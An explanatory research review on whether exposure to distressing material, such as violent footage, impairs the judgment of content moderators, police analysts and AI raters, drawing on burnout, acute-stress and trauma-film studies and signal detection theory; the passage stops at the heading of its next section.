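# Distressing and Destabilizing Content as a Cause of Degraded Human Judgment

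## What counts as impaired judgment?

Distressing content is material that upsets most people who see it, such as footage of killings, torture or sexual abuse. Several jobs require people to look at such material and make decisions about it. Content moderators decide whether online posts break a platform's rules, police analysts classify images of child sexual abuse, and some AI testers read and rate disturbing answers. Research on these workers deals mostly with their health. Whether the material also makes their decisions worse is a separate question, which matters to those who rely on the decisions, such as courts, platforms and companies that train AI systems on them.

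*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali et al., 2025) studies the mental health of moderators who sort flagged text, photos, audio and video and judge whether each item must come down. Suppose one of them opens a video of three men beating a fourth, on a platform that forbids such videos if the attackers filmed them to boast but permits them if a bystander filmed them as evidence. To tell which it is, the moderator has to watch closely, perhaps twice, with the sound on. The moderator may sleep badly for a week and still have given the right answer, while a colleague who has seen a thousand such videos may feel nothing and get it wrong.

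Harm and impairment can each occur without the other. The moderator who can't sleep has been harmed. Impairment is a measurable worsening or shift in a person's answers, so the colleague shows it if such mistakes have become more common.

### Harm without impairment

*Physician Illness, Disability, and Impairment*, a policy statement from the Federation of State Physician Health Programs, which represents American programs that support doctors with health problems, makes a similar distinction. It defines impairment as the inability to practice with reasonable skill and safety because of a health condition. A doctor can therefore be ill without being impaired, and in most cases the impairment passes. This is a high threshold, since a doctor who makes slightly more mistakes in a bad month still practices with reasonable skill. A lower threshold makes more sense for reviewers, because a small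 shift in judgment repeated over thousands of items can matter even when no single answer looks incompetent.

Some medical studies also count errors directly. *Burnout, depression, and medication errors among family physicians* (Abd Elsadek, Kassem and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 184 family doctors in Alexandria, Egypt, of whom 42% met the criteria for burnout. Two clinical pharmacists checked 50 prescriptions from each of 118 of these doctors. Doctors with burnout made errors at 1.09 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.27). For doctors with symptoms of depression, the ratio was 1.03. Neither result differs reliably from no effect, although the interval for burnout allows for an increase of a quarter. Errors were also common in these clinics, at about 46 for every 100 medicines, which could easily obscure a modest effect of burnout.

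Abd Elsadek and colleagues cite a study of 7,395 American surgical residents in which those with burnout were three times as likely as the others to report having made a harmful error, but their patients' measured outcomes were no worse. Burnout may make people judge themselves more harshly. A distressed reviewer's report of making more mistakes is therefore weak evidence that they actually made more, though it is decent evidence of distress.

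Harm does sometimes affect people's work. Mangory, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes*, reviewed eleven studies that measured patient care directly. Four found a clear link between doctors' burnout and worse outcomes, six did not, and one had mixed results. In one small study, burnt-out residents made fewer errors. Two of the studies that found no such link for burnout did link depression to errors. Depressed pediatric residents made 6.2 times as many medication errors as their colleagues, and depressive symptoms were also associated with errors in French intensive care units. The kind of harm therefore seems to matter, which is a reason to name it precisely.

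### Kinds of stress and trauma

Acute stress is the bodily and emotional response to a present threat or demand. The common definition, which appears in *Do stress hormones influence choice?*, adds that the demand must exceed what the person feels able to cope with. The response lasts minutes to hours and changes over that time. *The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner* (Krugers and Joëls, 2025) describes two phases, drawing mainly on experiments with male animals but noting human parallels. Within about 15 minutes of the stressor, vigilance rises and higher thinking gives way to simple habits. More than an hour later, slower hormonal effects favor flexible and goal-directed thinking. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite but correct conclusions if one tests people five minutes after a shocking video and the other tests them two hours after it.

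Secondary traumatic stress comes from exposure to other people's trauma. May, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Interventions to address empathy-based stress in mental health workers*, describe it as a second-hand form of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), with constant watchfulness, avoidance of reminders, and intrusions. An intrusion is an unwanted memory or image that comes to mind involuntarily. Gauthier and colleagues described it to their moderators as something that may be prompted by what the person sees or does, or may come out of nowhere. Secondary traumatic stress can set in suddenly, according to *Compassion satisfaction, burnout, and secondary traumatic stress in UK therapists*.

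Vicarious trauma develops more slowly, through contact with many victims, and alters what a person believes about other people, safety and the self, possibly permanently. Five of the 22 English police staff in *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* (Denk-Florea, Gancz and colleagues, 2020) described a change in this direction, which the researchers labeled protectiveness and mild paranoia. Such a change could plausibly alter a person's judgments even on days when they feel fine.

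Burnout doesn't require disturbing material, so a moderator who handled only copyright complaints could burn out. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which Abd Elsadek and colleagues quote, defines burnout as the result of prolonged, unmanaged stress at work, marked by exhaustion, mental distance or cynicism about the job, and reduced effectiveness. Workload and short staffing are typical causes.

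Desensitization is a weaker emotional response after repeated exposure to the same kind of material. It is not an illness, and the people who have it often welcome it. Twelve of the police staff Denk-Florea and colleagues interviewed mentioned it. One investigator felt sick and lightheaded at first but, after a few weeks, would happily have eaten sandwiches while viewing the evidence. Strong reactions returned only when the content was new. Two participants no longer felt much harm but were uneasy about the change and wondered whether it might be altering their sense of right and wrong, a possible impairment of judgment.

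Researchers distinguish these terms less clearly than the definitions suggest, and May and colleagues note that many authors use them interchangeably. The common term "compassion fatigue" began as a less stigmatizing name for secondary traumatic stress, but some writers now use it to cover burnout as well. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, call vicarious trauma a form of PTSD and cite a definition of burnout as the result of continual exposure to traumatic material. *Personal trauma history and secondary traumatic stress in mental health professionals*, a systematic review, instead attributes burnout to organizational pressure and explicitly not to work with traumatized patients. Because usage varies this much, it is safer to compare studies by what the researchers measured than by the terms they used.

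In 2013, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, changed the formal criteria for PTSD in a way that affects people who work at screens. It added repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details of traumatic events as a qualifying exposure, as with police officers who keep encountering the details of child abuse. Such exposure through electronic media, television, movies or pictures does not count "unless it is work-related" (Pai, Suris and North, *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the DSM-5*, 2017). The previous edition's looser wording had allowed researchers to count Americans who followed the attacks of September 11, 2001 through the media as exposed to trauma, and one estimate classed 4% of the population as probable PTSD cases. The manual's later text revision keeps the exception for work (Epocrates, *DSM-5-TR Diagnostic Criteria for Posttraumatic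 Stress Disorder*, 2024).

A moderator can therefore meet the exposure requirement for PTSD through images alone, and about a quarter of the moderators Gauthier and colleagues surveyed scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD. A diagnosis also requires symptoms that last more than a month and cause significant distress or trouble in functioning. Because distress without trouble in functioning is enough, a confirmed diagnosis doesn't establish whether the person's answers have changed.

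### Two ways to miss the same twenty items

Finding out whether answers have changed requires more than a single count of errors. Signal detection theory splits performance into two parts. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells harmful items from harmless ones. The decision threshold is how much evidence of harm the judge needs before calling an item harmful.

A reviewer in good condition might label as harmful 90 of 100 harmful items (hits) and 10 of 100 harmless ones (false alarms). The standard measure of sensitivity, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Here d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. The measure of the threshold, c, is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. Here c is zero, which means the reviewer leans toward neither label. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates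 explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, an experiment on perception, gives both formulas.

Suppose that after a month of watching violent footage, the reviewer catches only 80 of the harmful items. Two different changes could produce that result.

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0 | 180 |
| Raised threshold | 80 | about 4 | 2.56 | 0.44 | about 176 |
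| Lower sensitivity | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 | 160 |

When a reviewer's threshold rises, they can tell harmful items from harmless ones as well as before, but they need stronger evidence to call an item harmful. Overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%, while the number of harmful items the reviewer misses doubles. A manager who tracked only accuracy would probably not notice the change. When sensitivity falls, the reviewer has more trouble telling the two kinds of item apart, so they miss more harmful items and also flag more harmless ones.

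The remedies differ too. People adjust their threshold to the payoffs they face, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains. Clearer instructions, fresh examples of borderline cases or a heavier penalty for misses may bring it back down. The same pressure would backfire on the reviewer who has lost sensitivity. To reach 90 hits again at a d′ of 1.68, that reviewer would have to label more items harmful, including harmless ones, which would produce about 34 false alarms. Rest, more time, a better view of the item or a second opinion is more likely to help.

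Distress could also lower the threshold for judging an item harmful. A reviewer who had come to see danger everywhere, but whose sensitivity was unchanged, might score 96 hits and 20 false alarms. On a test containing only harmful items, the change would look like improvement because there would be no opportunity for false alarms.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, show how easily researchers can confuse a loss of sensitivity with a stricter threshold. For decades psychologists have studied people who watch for rare targets, such as an unusual jump of a clock hand, and have found that they catch fewer as time passes. Psychologists usually concluded that sensitivity had declined. But people in these tasks raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall, and without a visible drop, a stricter threshold looks the same as lost sensitivity. A company that checks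 its moderators by slipping known harmful items into the queue has a worse version of this problem, because it records no false alarms at all. It also needs harmless test items, including some that look bad at first glance. It needs many of both kinds, since chance alone moves a count of 90 hits in 100 by about three in either direction.

### Answers that fail in other ways

These calculations apply only if the reviewer looked at the item and tried to judge it, and some distressed people refuse to. Steiger and colleagues report that journalists distressed by traumatic events and footage became unwilling to take on certain kinds of investigation. A refusal is not recorded as a wrong answer, so if reviewers skip the worst items, the remaining ones are easier and measured accuracy can hold steady or even rise.

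Others rush. They may want to get a video off the screen, but they may equally be trying to meet the quotas for speed and accuracy that Steiger and colleagues describe, so quick, careless answers don't prove distress. Some people look away from the material. Two of the police staff interviewed by Denk-Florea and colleagues said they sometimes had to avert their eyes, or wanted to. Someone who looks away at the decisive moment and answers anyway is partly guessing. This will usually show up in the counts as lower sensitivity, even though the person could have judged the item well by watching it.

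A reviewer may also fill a gap with invented details. One of the police interviewees remarked that with a single image, unlike a video, you tend to make up the story in your head. That remark was about emotional impact and does not show that anyone reported a false detail. Invented details are still worth checking for wherever reviewers write descriptions or reasons as well as choosing a label, because a correct label counts as a hit even if the written account is invented.

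These distinctions matter for AI oversight because models can be trained on overseers' answers. An overseer is a person whose judgments developers use to check, train or correct an AI system. In an amplification tree, the system answers a hard question by passing parts of it to many people, or to models that imitate them, and combining the replies. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealized, unlimited version, in which each human can consult further copies of the same arrangement. Distillation then trains a fast model to imitate the slower system's answers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed HCH, has raised the problem of human vulnerabilities inside such a system. If disturbing material had raised the decision threshold of the people in the tree, a distilled model could learn the raised threshold and keep it after the people had recovered.

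## Do acute stress and negative emotion make people reason worse?

Disturbing material could change a reviewer's answers by causing acute stress. To study the effects of acute stress, psychologists usually stress half a group of volunteers, perhaps by making them give a speech to a stern panel or hold a hand in icy water, and then give everyone the same mental test. On average, the stressed half does slightly worse on tests of memory and mental flexibility. It is less clear that they make worse decisions. People with strong feelings about a subject sometimes reason better about it.

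### What stress does to the brain, and when

When a stressor begins, the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body to fight or flee, immediately speeds up the heart and releases adrenaline and noradrenaline. A slower chain of signals runs from the brain to the adrenal glands, which release the hormone cortisol. Cortisol peaks about 20 to 40 minutes after the stressor begins, as Mulay, Doehring and colleagues (2025) explain in *Making decisions immediately post-stress*.

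Both parts affect the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that people use to plan, hold information in mind and override habits. *Urban noise-induced stress and decision-making* describes the fast mechanism. A surge of noradrenaline and similar chemicals triggers reactions inside prefrontal cells that weaken their connections to each other, and deeper regions that govern emotion and habit gain influence. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* (Kluwe-Schiavon, Viola and colleagues, 2017) links the shift from early vigilance to later flexible thinking with competition between two brain networks, one that detects urgent things and one for deliberate control.

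Within minutes, cortisol changes how brain cells signal, and later it changes which of their genes are active. Researchers can study it separately by giving people the hormone without stressing them. Kluwe-Schiavon and colleagues summarize a meta-analysis that statistically pooled many such experiments. Cortisol impaired working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind, from about 15 to 73 minutes after the dose and improved it after that.

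In *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) pooled experiments that used real stressors and found that the loss of working memory grew with the delay before the test. If stress worked only through cortisol, a shaken reviewer could expect to recover within an hour or so, but they suspect the immune system is also involved, because stress releases inflammatory molecules that impair working memory and peak later than cortisol. The trend is uncertain because it disappeared once they accounted for how carefully each experiment had isolated the effect of stress. Geissler, Frings and Domes (2025), in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing*, found that working memory was most impaired in the first 10 minutes and again after 25 minutes.

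Because of this delay, stress from one item in a work queue may affect decisions on later ones. A moderator who watches a video of a killing at 9:00 may reach peak cortisol at 9:30, while sorting spam. A manager who checked only the decisions on violent videos would miss any resulting mistakes on harmless-looking items.

Brain scans give some support to the idea that stress weakens prefrontal control. Mulay and colleagues scanned 40 young adults who did mental arithmetic against a deadline always shorter than their own average answering time, then immediately chose between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. The researchers expected more prefrontal activity after stress because they thought deciding would take more effort. *Neural correlates of acute-induced stress and decision-making under risk*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, reports less activity in a prefrontal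 area important for deliberate control and suggests that people may have decided less carefully and taken fewer risks. However, the gamble and the guaranteed payment were worth the same on average, so neither choice was a mistake, and the scans can't show that anyone's judgment got worse.

### How large is the effect?

Shields and colleagues pooled 51 studies of 2,486 people. The studies tested three executive functions, the mental abilities people use to direct their own thinking. These were working memory, cognitive flexibility and inhibition, which means either ignoring distractions or holding back an automatic action. The effect size, g, is the gap between the stressed and unstressed groups in standard deviations, and a negative value means stressed people performed worse. The last column shows where the average stressed person would rank among unstressed people if scores followed a bell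 curve.

| Ability | What a typical task requires | g (95% interval) | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Compare each letter with one heard several letters ago | −0.20 (−0.33 to −0.06) | 42nd |
| Cognitive flexibility | Sort cards by a rule that keeps changing | −0.30 (−0.58 to −0.02) | 38th |
| Cognitive inhibition | Attend to a target and ignore distractions | −0.21 (−0.38 to −0.04) | 42nd |
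| Response inhibition | Stop a habitual key press on a signal | +0.30 (0.02 to 0.57) | 62nd |

These effects are small, and the estimate for flexibility rests on only six studies. The loss in working memory also depended on the difficulty of the task. It was 0.30 for demanding tasks and 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, for easier ones. A reviewer who only has to recognize a beheading would probably cope, but one who has to remember a long policy, with its exceptions for news and education, while following a chaotic video is more likely to be impaired.

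The estimated loss rose to 0.52 under the most tightly controlled conditions with a demanding task, which would put the average stressed person at about the 30th percentile. These conditions excluded smokers, people who were ill and people on medication, so the figure is a better guide to the effect stress can have than to its usual effect in an ordinary workforce.

Some single experiments have found much larger effects. Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues (2016, *Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions*) gave 20 people a difficult addition task and played unpleasant noises when they made errors, while another 20 people relaxed. On a test of switching between numbers and letters, the stressed group averaged 70 seconds and the relaxed group 51, with no overlap between the groups. The difference was 4.9 standard deviations, roughly 16 times the pooled estimate for flexibility.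 The researchers looked for outliers and found none. But the stressed group had also done about 20 minutes of hard arithmetic while the others rested, so fatigue may explain part of the gap, and the pooled figures are a safer guide.

Bodily measures of stress poorly predict who will do worse. In the pooled studies, a larger rise in cortisol did not go with a larger loss of working memory, and Starcke and colleagues found no link between increases in people's heart rates and their scores. A company that gave its moderators heart-rate monitors would therefore learn little about whose answers to double-check. Symptoms of depression may be more informative. A systematic review summarized in Neuroscience News' *Stress Hampers Emotional Regulation in Anxiety, Depression & BPD* found that stress disrupts working memory more in people with depression, including those whose symptoms are too mild for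 a diagnosis. If so, a reviewer whom the work has already harmed might lose more accuracy on a stressful day than a healthy colleague.

### The dispute over inhibition

The improvement in response inhibition is the most surprising result in the table. Shields and colleagues proposed that stress weakens control over thoughts but strengthens control over movements, which would help an animal that has to fight or run. Dang (2017), in a commentary on *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected that the result depended on how Shields and colleagues had sorted the tasks.

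One of the disputed tasks, the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), asks people to press a key for every digit except one. Shields and colleagues had counted it as a test of cognitive inhibition, the ability to ignore distractions. Dang argued that it tests response inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic press. When he moved the four SART studies into the response inhibition group, the benefit of stress shrank to 0.06, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.29. He also argued that several other tasks do not test inhibition, including one that asks people to repeat a list of digits, which he considered a test of memory. That left only four studies of cognitive inhibition, and he had doubts about two of them.

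Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the original sorting. SART scores correlate with scores on other tests of sustained attention, but not with scores on classic tests of response inhibition. Stress also lowered SART scores by 0.29, much as it lowered scores on the other attention tasks, but it raised scores on the response inhibition tasks. The first argument is stronger, because the second uses the disputed effect of stress to decide which tasks belong together. Shields agreed with Dang that the effect on inhibition remained an open question. Shields and Yonelinas (2018), replying to other critics, also agreed that studies of acute stress and executive functions need more rigorous methods and concepts.

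Another reason to doubt the benefit is that only one of the six studies originally in the response inhibition group had an interval that excluded zero. According to a footnote, that study was also one of only two in the meta-analysis whose stressor nobody had checked against a biological measure.

Whatever ability the SART measures, the task closely resembles the work of a reviewer who approves nearly every post and must stop at the rare harmful one. In the SART studies, people tended to perform worse under stress. Dang combined these with two similar studies and estimated an effect of −0.13, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.07. This is weak evidence that stress makes people miss more items, and no evidence that it helps people catch them.

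### From weaker memory to worse decisions

A small loss of memory does not necessarily lead to a worse decision. Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* points out that people can compensate, for instance by paying closer attention when they have trouble remembering. This is a reason to look at decisions directly.

*Effects of stress on decisions under uncertainty*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand of 32 datasets with 1,829 participants, found that stress moved people toward riskier and less profitable choices by 0.17 standard deviations overall. The effect was 0.26 in tasks where chasing rewards and taking risks was a losing strategy, and 0.01 in the rest. Kluwe-Schiavon and colleagues relay two possible explanations. Stress may make large, immediate rewards more attractive and losses easier to ignore, or it may make people choose haphazardly, before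 they have considered all the options. In a reviewer, the first would resemble a shifted decision threshold and the second a loss of sensitivity.

Even so, we can't tell from these results which way a reviewer would err. A casino game has an obvious risky option, but in moderation it is risky both to leave a doubtful video up and to remove one that may be genuine evidence. The direction of the error may also change with time. *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner* describes an experiment that offered people lotteries immediately after a stressor and at 20 and 45 minutes from its onset, and found that the effect of stress depended on the delay.

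Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?*, tested something closer to judgment from evidence. They had 28 male students put a hand in near-freezing water and sing on camera, and compared them with 29 in a milder condition. In a betting game, the stressed men adjusted their stakes less to the odds. In another game, one option paid more immediately and the other raised later payments, which players had to discover over 250 rounds. The stressed men chose the long-term option less often. However, men who were anxious by temperament did somewhat better than calmer men when stressed and unsure of the odds, so anxious people are not necessarily unsuited to stressful jobs.

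*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 studies in which people chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Forbes and colleagues had expected stress to make people favor the smaller sum, but it made no reliable difference (−0.18, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.20). The interval is wide enough that there could be a moderate effect, but there is no sign of a consistent one. The type of stressor, whether physical, social or both, made no difference either. Forbes and colleagues left out tasks in which people had to learn the payoffs by trial and error, like the one Yang's students faced, so both results could be right if stress interferes with learning from experience but doesn't affect patience.

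An older meta-analysis found a moderate-to-large link between stress and impatience, but Forbes and colleagues point out that most of its studies had not induced stress. Many used questionnaires about stressful lives, and people with hard lives may have good reasons to prefer money now. The same caution applies to surveys that compare distressed moderators with their calmer colleagues.

Newer work has not settled how stress hormones affect decisions. In *Unpacking the link between hormonal fluctuations and risk-taking*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues reviewed studies published up to February 2025 and described the earlier findings as inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. Shields et al. (2016), a separate experiment led by the first author of the meta-analysis, even found that acute stress raised people's scores on a test of everyday decision-making skill.

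Stress hormones may also affect how well people know when they are wrong. *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* describes an experiment in which taking a drug form of cortisol made people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right, regardless of how stressed they felt. That could matter when a company has a second person check an answer only if the first reviewer feels unsure about it.

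### Reasoning about things that upset people

People can feel grief or disgust without a racing heart or a surge of cortisol, so researchers need to test the effects of negative emotion separately from those of acute stress. Logic problems are useful for this because their correct answers don't depend on anyone's feelings. Suppose someone argues that if an attack is real, there will be blood, and since this video shows blood, the attack is real. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a video of a staged attack can show blood too, but a horrified viewer might accept it.

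The psychologist Isabelle Blanchette has run many experiments with problems of this type. In *Reasoning about emotional and neutral materials* (2004), Blanchette and Anne Richards found that people made more logical errors when the problems contained emotional words. They then paired neutral words with unpleasant pictures until the words took on an emotional charge. People reasoned worse about those words too, which makes it unlikely that emotional topics are simply harder to reason about.

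A later study, *Reasoning about emotional contents following shocking terrorist attacks* (Blanchette et al., 2007), had the opposite result. It tested people in London, in Manchester and in London, Ontario, after the London bombings of July 2005. The group closest to the attacks reasoned most accurately about terrorism. They may have cared more about getting the answer right, or spent more time thinking about the subject. The groups were not randomly assigned, so they may also have differed in other ways.

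Jung, Wranke and colleagues (2014), in *How emotions affect logical reasoning*, looked for a similar advantage and found none. They first altered people's moods with false feedback on an intelligence test. Those told they had done badly reasoned worst, but those told they had done very well also reasoned worse than people in a neutral mood. In further experiments, people afraid of spiders did worse on problems about spiders, but people with exam anxiety did no worse on problems about exams.

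These results may differ because some emotion comes from something unrelated, such as a bad test score, and some is about the subject itself. Unrelated emotion distracts people, while emotion about the subject can give them a reason to think hard. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the spider experiment the fear was about the subject and people still did worse. Perhaps it also matters what the emotion makes people want to do, though none of these experiments tested that directly. Someone with a phobia wants to get away from spiders, whereas many Londoners presumably wanted to understand what had happened. By that reasoning, an investigator determined to identify a victim might think more clearly than a moderator who just wants the video to end, even if both are equally upset.

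### Cold water, public speaking and disturbing footage

In the standard public-speaking test, a volunteer gives a speech and does mental arithmetic in front of a critical audience. *Association of Exercise with Inhibitory Control and Prefrontal Brain Activity* explains that pressure to perform, lack of control and fear of being judged usually produce the largest rises in cortisol. A person watching a violent video alone has no audience and can often pause it. In these respects, taking the test is more like working under speed and accuracy quotas, as many moderators do, than like watching the footage.

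Cold water is an even poorer match for distressing content, because it hurts but has no meaning to think about afterwards. Starcke and Brand found that stressors that depend on how a person interprets events, such as public speaking, affected decisions by 0.19 standard deviations, while purely physical ones had no reliable effect (0.09). Footage of a murder also upsets people because of what it means, so 0.19 is probably the better guide to its effect.

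Shields and colleagues rated each stressor on a five-step scale of severity and put watching stressful videos on the lowest step. Each step up added about 0.13 to the loss of working memory. This is only weak evidence that disturbing footage has little effect, because they based the scale on what raises cortisol, and cortisol did not predict the loss. Their examples of stressful videos also may not have resembled the material that moderators see.

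These experiments differ most from a reviewer's work in what people judge. In most of them, the stressor ends and the volunteers then do an unrelated task with letters, cards or money. Only four of the 51 studies used emotional material in the test, too few for Shields and colleagues to analyze. A reviewer has to judge the same item that causes the stress. If stress draws attention to whatever seems threatening, it might make a reviewer more likely to notice a weapon and to overlook the caption that identifies the clip as news. Experiments that use distressing films as the stressor are closer to a reviewer's situation, though they too usually test people on something other than the film.

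## What happens to thinking right after graphic footage?

Psychologists have studied healthy volunteers' reactions to distressing films since the 1960s, when Horowitz and Lazarus pioneered the method now called the trauma film paradigm, according to *Intrusive Memories of Trauma in the Laboratory*. Researchers mostly use it to study how trauma symptoms begin, so they measure mood and memory. Few have tested how well the viewers think. The few relevant experiments suggest that disturbing images cause mistakes while they are on the screen. Evidence of mistakes in the hour afterwards is much weaker, and there is almost none for the following week.

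### A film, two mood ratings and a diary

The films usually last 10 to 15 minutes. Some show real injury and death, such as the aftermath of car crashes, and others are fiction. For *Experimental trauma rapidly modifies functional connectivity*, Gvozdanovic, Seifritz and colleagues (2020) showed 37 women a 14-minute scene of rape and assault from the film *Irreversible*, while 36 others watched harmless scenes with the same characters. *Investigating the effect of a nap following experimental trauma on analogue PTSD symptoms* describes a similar comparison in which the neutral film was about blue whales.

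Clark, Mackay and Holmes (2014), in *Low emotional response to traumatic footage is associated with an absence of analogue flashbacks*, combined 16 similar experiments. Volunteers rated emotions such as fear, sadness and calm from 0 to 10 before and after watching traumatic footage, which they tried to imagine was happening to them or around them. For the next week, they kept a diary, divided into morning, afternoon and evening, of every moment of the film that came to mind unbidden as a picture, a sound or a bodily sensation. They described each memory, and the researchers counted only those they could match to a scene.

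Across the 458 people in these experiments, mood worsened by an average of 1.8 points. They averaged 5.5 intrusions over the week, although 71 had none and some had far more. Each extra point of worsened mood multiplied a person's odds of having any intrusions by about 1.7.

Comparisons with neutral films confirm that the content matters. In the experiment by Gvozdanovic and colleagues, average mood fell from 48 to 34, on a scale from 12 to 60, among women who watched the rape scene, and from 49 to 47 among those who watched a neutral film. The women who saw the rape scene also had more intrusions, and their resting heart rates rose. Gvozdanovic and colleagues write that, in earlier work, symptoms after such films lasted for hours or days and declined within a week.

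In 13 of the 16 pooled experiments, the volunteers returned after a week and answered true-or-false questions about the film. They got 64% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is a poor score for people who had tried to immerse themselves in the film, and it suggests that a reviewer shouldn't rely on memory to justify a decision made a week earlier. The pooled data include nobody who watched a neutral film, so the score doesn't show that distress harmed their memory.

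### The next second

A disturbing picture can slow people down almost immediately. *Developmental Trajectories of Regulating Attentional Selection Over Time* describes an experiment in which 11- to 13-year-olds glimpsed a photograph and then decided whether a string of letters was a real word. Emotionally intense photographs delayed their answers by up to about 50 milliseconds compared with neutral ones. Pleasant photographs had this effect too, so the cause may be emotional intensity rather than horror. A reviewer who has several seconds to decide would hardly notice such a delay.

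Mistakes are a more serious problem. *Characterizing the effects of emotional distraction on sustained attention and subsequent memory* (Esterman, Agnoli and colleagues, 2025) tested for them with a task much like the SART. *Negative images hijack attention and linger in memory, new study shows* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiment. For almost ten minutes, 64 people watched digits fade into one another and pressed a button for every digit except 3. They were told to ignore the photographs behind the digits. Participants made more errors and responded 20 to 30 milliseconds more slowly when the photographs were unpleasant, such as images of injured animals or distressed people, than when they were pleasant or neutral. In a surprise test half an hour later, participants remembered the unpleasant photographs best.

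Esterman and colleagues found the same result in a second group of 50 people, for whom they replaced the neutral photographs with blank backgrounds, and again when some participants repeated the task in a brain scanner months later. The photographs were mild by a content moderator's standards, and the participants may have noticed that the unpleasant ones came in blocks. Even so, this is the best evidence that disturbing images make people worse at something else they are trying to do.

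Reviewers face the same conflict when the most upsetting part of an item is not the part that decides the answer. A moderator may need to read a banner in the background to learn who filmed a killing, while a body in the foreground draws their attention. If the moderator only needs to decide whether the video shows a body, that pull on their attention might even help.

Concentrating harder on the task may not solve the problem. *Exogenous (automatic) attention to emotional stimuli*, a review, concludes from 49 studies that emotional distractors affect people's performance about as much whether the main task is easy or hard. It also concludes, from only eight studies, that these distractors still capture attention when people are judging emotional pictures, as reviewers of graphic footage often do. However, another review, *Current research and emerging directions in emotion-cognition interactions*,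 points out that emotional distraction doesn't impair performance in every experiment.

### The next hour

After the footage ends, a reviewer opens the next item. The experiment that best matches this situation is Jones's (2020) dissertation, *The Relationship Between Adverse Childhood Experiences, Acute Stress, and Working Memory*. Jones tested 52 American students before and after a four-minute video. For 28 of them, the video contained footage from school shootings in Mexico and in Parkland, Florida, and interviews with survivors of the Columbine shooting. The rest watched ordinary classroom activities. In each test, the students saw sequences of four to nine digits and tried to type them back in order.

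The shooting video clearly upset people. On a 10-to-50 scale of negative feelings, the scores of those who watched it rose from 14.5 to 19.0, while the others' scores fell from 13.7 to 11.3. The results for memory were less clear.

| Video | Sequences correct before | Sequences correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| School shootings | 69.9% | 60.6% | −9.4 points |
| Classroom | 65.3% | 61.8% | −3.5 points |

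People who saw the shootings lost about six points more than the others, but individual scores varied so much that chance could easily explain the gap. Jones calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about twice as likely if the video had no effect on the change in scores as if it had one, which is weak evidence for no effect.

This doesn't prove that the video was harmless. Six points is between 0.3 and 0.45 standard deviations, depending on whether we use the spread of scores before or after the video. That is larger than the average loss of 0.20 that Shields and colleagues found when they pooled experiments on stress and working memory. Reliably detecting a loss of 0.20 by comparing two groups once would take roughly 400 people in each group. The test could also have missed a brief loss, because the digits alone took nearly eight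 minutes to appear and a loss that lasted only a minute or two would barely have changed the average.

In an earlier experiment that Jones describes, Gärtner and colleagues did find an impairment. They showed 31 men a violent clip from a French film and a neutral video, separated by a 20-minute break. After each one, the men did a working memory task at three levels of difficulty. They did worse on the harder trials after the violent clip, which fits the pooled finding that stress mainly affects demanding memory tasks. Comparing each man with himself also removes much of the variation that troubled Jones, though a sample of 31 men is small.

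Another dissertation had the opposite result. Vines (2014), in *Dispositional mindfulness and working memory in the context of acute stress*, showed 67 students 24 photographs of death and mutilation for six seconds each. Before and after, the students checked arithmetic problems while trying to remember words. They recalled 30.2 words before the photographs and 31.7 afterwards. But everyone saw the photographs, so we can't tell how much the students would have improved through practice alone, and practice could have hidden a small loss caused by the photographs.

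Victor, Jacquet and El Massioui (2024), in *Exploring stress response's role in executive function impairments*, argue that experiments like Jones's test people too late. Once the stressor is gone, they say, the brain's stress response probably stops competing with the circuits needed for the test, so the researcher misses the worst period. The errors people made while unpleasant photographs were on the screen are consistent with this. But the men who watched the violent clip took their test after it ended, so some of the loss can apparently outlast the footage.

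Footage may also change how people see things that resemble it. Two hours after the film, Gvozdanovic and colleagues asked the women to rate pictures, including harmless stills from the two films, such as one of the tunnel where the rape takes place. Women who had watched the rape scene reacted more negatively to these stills than the others did, but the two groups gave similar ratings to unrelated pictures, both unpleasant and neutral. This looks like a narrow shift in judgment rather than a generally more negative outlook. It isn't necessarily an error, since the tunnel means something different to a person who knows what happened there.

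Chouinard-Gaouette and Blanchette (2024), in *Validation of a Trauma Film*, found a related effect on speed. They showed a trauma film to 22 people and a neutral one to 17, then asked them to tell real words from invented ones. Those who had seen the trauma film recognized words related to it faster. A moderator who has just watched a stabbing might likewise spot a knife sooner in the next video. The moderator might also see a knife that isn't there, which would mean a lower decision threshold, but neither experiment tested for such false alarms.

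### The following week

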